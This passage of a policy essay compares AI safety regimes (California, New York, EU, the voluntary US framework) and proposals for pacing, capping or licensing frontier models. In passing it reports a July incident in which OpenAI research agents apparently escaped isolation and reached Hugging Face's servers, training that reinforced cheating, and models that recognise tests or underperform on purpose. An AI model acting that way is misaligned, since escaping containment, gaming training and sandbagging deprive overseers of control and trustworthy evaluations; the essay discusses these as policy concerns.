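California requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including with hostile prompts, reduce the risks they find and protect the weights from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this, and companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model. The code covers a model's whole life, including its development. But the Act applies to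 models that a developer places on the European market, so a research model that never leaves the company probably falls outside it.

A developer has 15 days to report an incident to California, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York will require a report within 72 hours. Deadlines in the European code range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

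The difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day reporting deadline could have mattered in July. If OpenAI had been required to report the 27 June alert about the agents' message board, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, and a 15-day deadline on 12 July, the day after they did. But staff saw no need to stop the test, so they would probably not have thought the alert worth reporting.

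California's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the July attack injured nobody. The attack could still count under a provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI's lawyers could dispute.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. If a precaution cost $40 million, a company that compared only that cost with California's fine would pay the fine, though it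 might still fear bad publicity or lawsuits.

### The voluntary American framework

The federal government has no equivalent law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes its aims as promoting innovation and reducing burdensome regulation. The order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

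Officials reviewed the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), the threshold that determines which models qualify is classified. The public therefore cannot tell whether a company that skipped the tests should have taken them.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order, so a company that declines a voluntary test takes a commercial risk. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system. Such a system can stop a dangerous release, but developers have no published standard to meet, and outsiders have no way to check the decisions.

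In late September, six AI companies signed a separate White House accord on "super intelligence", promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These promises could cover internal use, which the 30-day tests do not. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "police yourselves". The White House was still considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

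In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called the June order a step in the right direction but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". Voluntary rules are quicker to introduce. The government finished its framework in two months, while the EU took more than four years to bring its rules for general-purpose models into effect. But a company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive, which may be when the commitment matters most.

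| Rule | In force | Main duty before release | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Yes, through the framework and regular summaries to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | Yes, in similar terms |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar plans, with yearly outside audits | Probably, as it resembles the other two state laws |
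| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Test the model and reduce systemic risks | Only in part, for models that also go on the market |
| US voluntary framework | August 2026 | Offer the model for testing up to 30 days before release | No |

Most of these rules combine plans published beforehand with reports and fines afterwards. They should help officials notice a harm and trace it to a developer, but they do little to guarantee that anyone can stop the system or that the harm will be small.

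### Models below the threshold

A law that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power may miss some of the best ones. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier.

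Most of that year's Claude models may therefore not count as frontier models under California law, although the law includes computing power used in later rounds of training and McCandlish was talking about single training runs. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because training one larger model is enough, but the duties to report on new models and on incidents apply only to frontier models.

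The compute threshold will cover fewer models each year if developers keep finding more efficient training methods. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates these gains at about 400% a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now would take a fifth as many in a year and a twenty-fifth as many in two years. Ball adds that early thresholds missed "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning after initial training.

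He proposes regulating frontier companies as a whole, including every model they build for internal use. This seems better than constantly adjusting a number, since there are few such companies and they are well known. But it would subject some harmless models to supervision and could miss a small newcomer with an unusually efficient method.

### Approval before training or release

Congress could go further and require developers to get government approval. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes three American agencies whose methods could be adapted. The aviation regulator certifies an aircraft's design, then separately approves its production. The FDA oversees a drug from early research through monitoring after sale. The nuclear regulator requires permission both to build a reactor and to run it, and requires features that prevent accidents. A similar scheme for AI could require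 approval before a developer trains a model, before it offers access to a hosted model, and before it publishes the weights. It could also require safeguards against accidents, such as keeping a model off outside networks and blocking it from copying itself out.

In June Amodei proposed a limited version of this idea. The government could block dangerous deployments, and penalties would rise with a company's global revenue. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, at companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. This computing threshold is lower than the one in California's law, so the rules would cover models that California's law does not.

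By September, Amodei wanted AI development to slow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI's capabilities were advancing too fast for risk prevention to keep up. In November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026), companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks each time they start training a model or using it internally. The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do in banks. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels unless their safety and security had improved to match.

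This plan covers the stages that the existing laws mostly leave to the developer. It would have applied to the research model behind the July attack while that model was in training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei thus wants both prior rules and liability, the combination that often did best in Shavell's model.

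The evaluators' independence would depend on who controls what they publish. When METR examined Anthropic in October, the company could redact anything that was not public. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a legitimate concern, but a law could require that a regulator receive the full report and the public receive only the redacted version.

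### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

To limit how quickly AI can help improve AI, Amodei's plan would also make developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to build the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. During the wait, its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

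Suppose the first generation of models takes 180 days to build, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. Ten generations would take about 360 days, with the last six arriving in just over three weeks. A 14-day wait after each generation would extend the total to about 500 days, and a 90-day wait to about 1,260 days, or nearly three and a half years. The wait has little effect while progress is slow but becomes the main limit on speed when progress is very fast, which is when people most need time to check what they have built.

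The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. A developer might also improve its models in many small steps, none of which produces a "significantly more capable" model. Someone would have to measure how much more capable each model is than the last, and the companies disagree about how to do that.

### Limits on capability

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for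 Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". On this view, even a model with good aims could be too capable for people to supervise.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing such limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that loss alone would make a poor limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, and figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) show how much this omission matters. The index in the table below measures general capability.

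| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, though their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

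According to oaoage, Kaplan also warned that a company could shift its loss by changing what it trains on or how it formats the test. A limit might also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The July attack supports that worry, because OpenAI found that training had reinforced some kinds of cheating. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but someone must decide what to do when their results conflict.

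### Tools for a slowdown, and a ban

In July, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for the tools for a slowdown but not for a limit. IFP, a Washington think tank, summarises the letter in three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously risky, and having the option to slow down is a good way to address those risks. Someone who doubts the first claim could still support the request, because the tools would take time to build and nobody would have to use them.

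Miotti (2026) goes much further in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, arguing that governments should ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The great advantage of a ban over approval is that no regulator has to judge whether a particular superintelligence is safe. But officials would still have to define what they were forbidding, recognise when a system was about to meet that definition, and detect violations in other countries.

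Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He cites AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and he believes developers can make it safe. If they cannot, the benefits are a much weaker reason to proceed. The dispute over a ban therefore depends largely on whether AI can be developed safely, and neither side has shown whether it can.

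### The case for innovation without permission

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, gave the best-known defence of the opposite approach in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that those who want to restrict them should have to show that serious harm is likely. In his view, society can deal with most problems as they appear, through lawsuits, consumer protection and social pressure. He also argues that policies based on the worst imaginable outcome prevent the best ones, and that few people notice the loss because nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited from a medicine that was never developed.

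Amodei has experienced the harm of delay himself, since his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If AI can speed up medical research as much as he expects, even a short delay may lead to many preventable deaths. A licensing office would also face more pressure to delay than to approve, because the public blames officials far more for the disasters they permit than for the discoveries they postpone.

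Thierer makes an exception for harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, where he accepts some precaution. This narrows his disagreement with Amodei to how much evidence of such harm the government needs before it acts. If the government waits until the danger is immediate, it may be too late to write a rule. The permissionless approach is therefore convincing for the many companies that build ordinary products with AI, but less convincing for the few that train the most capable models.

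### Private certifiers

Ball assumes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, but he doubts that a central regulator could keep up. He proposes that the government license several private bodies to set and check safety standards. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that joined would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return the law would protect them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The certifiers would compete, so the government could compare their methods instead of relying on one.

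The scheme would probably adapt faster than a federal agency, and unlike the White House accord, it offers companies a legal reward for joining. But developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Steamboat inspectors whose only income came from the owners they inspected were not very effective. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they depend on the government recognising a lax certifier, which requires some expertise of its own.

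The protection from lawsuits also weakens developers' incentive to prevent harm. Amodei opposes any such exchange. But Ball's protection covers only misuse by customers, so developers would still be liable for accidents in their own tests. It would not have protected OpenAI in July, when no customer was involved.

### Regulatory capture

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, because testing and audits cost a giant company a small share of its revenue but could cripple a rival that has just crossed the threshold. A company that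 helps write the rules can also favour the safety methods it already uses.

The exemption for smaller companies partly answers this charge, as does Anthropic's decision to delay its own next model. But Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the one it recommends for the law, so it gives up less than the proposal would require of everyone. A self-interested motive also doesn't show that a rule is bad. Western steamboat owners helped shape the 1852 law, which still seems to have saved lives.

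Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Companies that cannot be trusted to propose rules can hardly be trusted to operate without any, so regulatory capture is a better argument for letting outsiders write the rules than for having none.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

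An approval scheme could also fail in court. The First Amendment protects speech, and American courts are hostile to "prior restraints", in which the government blocks speech before it happens. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program, and a federal court agreed that software could be speech. On appeal, judges distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, but the case never became binding precedent.

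Mark and Scher conclude that the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which resemble machine code more than an essay. They expect courts to accept approval requirements if the procedure gives developers adequate legal safeguards. A law that classified AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to prove that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

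They see administrative law as the larger obstacle to requiring approval. Courts expect Congress to authorise major new powers clearly, so an agency could not create a licensing system on its own. Even with that authority, its ordinary rulemaking procedures might be too slow. Congress could reduce both problems in the text of the law. The law should also state when a developer gains a legal right to its approval, because the government would then owe the developer a fair procedure before taking that right away.

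### Foreign competition

Strict American rules might let a country without them take the lead. According to Parekh, Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A 90-day wait that set them back by the full 90 days would use up a quarter to half of that lead, and a second or third wait could eliminate the rest.

Amodei proposes tightening controls on exports to China while seeking an agreement with it on safety. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and IFP recommends that they jointly develop guidelines and prepare ways to verify each other's compliance. Export controls may slow Chinese developers but might also make an agreement harder to reach. Verification would also have to cover efficient training methods, which are much easier to hide than data centres.

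The argument from competition is strongest for misuse, because a country that is ahead can build defences before hostile users have the same abilities. It is weaker for loss of control, because a country gains nothing by being first to build a system that nobody can stop. Skipping safety checks to stay ahead may therefore reduce the danger of misuse while increasing the danger of losing control.

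### Certifying what nobody understands

Approval schemes face a difficulty apart from industry lobbying. If developers cannot explain or predict their own models, government inspectors cannot be expected to either. METR's October assessment examined how much AI speeds up research, which should be easier than proving that a model is safe. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, yet much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained uncertain about it.

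Certification does not always require an explanation of how a product works. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials have shown what it does, although nobody fully knows how it works. Those trials are informative because lithium acts the same way whether or not anyone is studying the patient, but an AI model that can recognise a test may behave differently during one.

Rare failures are hard to rule out even if a model behaves identically in tests and in use. A tester who runs n independent trials and sees no failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million tasks therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If customers gave that agent 100 million tasks a day, it could still fail up to 100 times a day. That may be acceptable if each failure is a wrong invoice, but not if a failure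 could cause an irreversible disaster.

One answer is to place the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does. In a lawsuit, the victim usually has to prove the case, so missing evidence helps the company. Under an approval scheme, missing evidence prevents release, which gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests and research. But the standard of proof has to be realistic. Requiring proof that a model will never do harm would amount to a ban, and accepting any well-written argument would make approval a formality.

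Regulators can also limit something easier to measure than safety. They can count chips and training operations before a model exists, and test its abilities before release. These limits don't depend on knowing a model's aims, because a model that cannot write a working cyberattack cannot carry one out. But the earliest measures are also the least precise, as the figures for computing power and loss show. Ability tests come later and can miss what a model can do, because the tester asked in the wrong way or the model deliberately underperformed. Limits are therefore most useful with a wide margin, which also makes them more expensive.

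The most practical answer is to release models in stages and keep the ability to withdraw them. A developer could first run a model in an isolated environment, then open it to a few staff, then to some vetted customers, and then to the public through a hosted service. A regulator would only have to decide whether the evidence from one stage justified the next, rather than certify in advance that the model was safe for every use. If something went wrong, the developer could return to an earlier stage. Staged release lets regulators learn from real events, which is the main strength of after-the-fact regulation, while trying to keep those events small.

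The first stage is the most difficult because it involves the newest models. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's published figures include three unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the November model is markedly more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. OpenAI's agents also broke out at this stage. Staged release is therefore only as safe as the company's internal isolation and monitoring. The published frameworks describe these measures, but no American official has to approve them.

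Publishing the weights is the last stage because a developer can never undo it, so a staged system should require the strongest evidence at that point. None of the laws now in force in California or the EU, or about to take effect in New York and Illinois, requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights.
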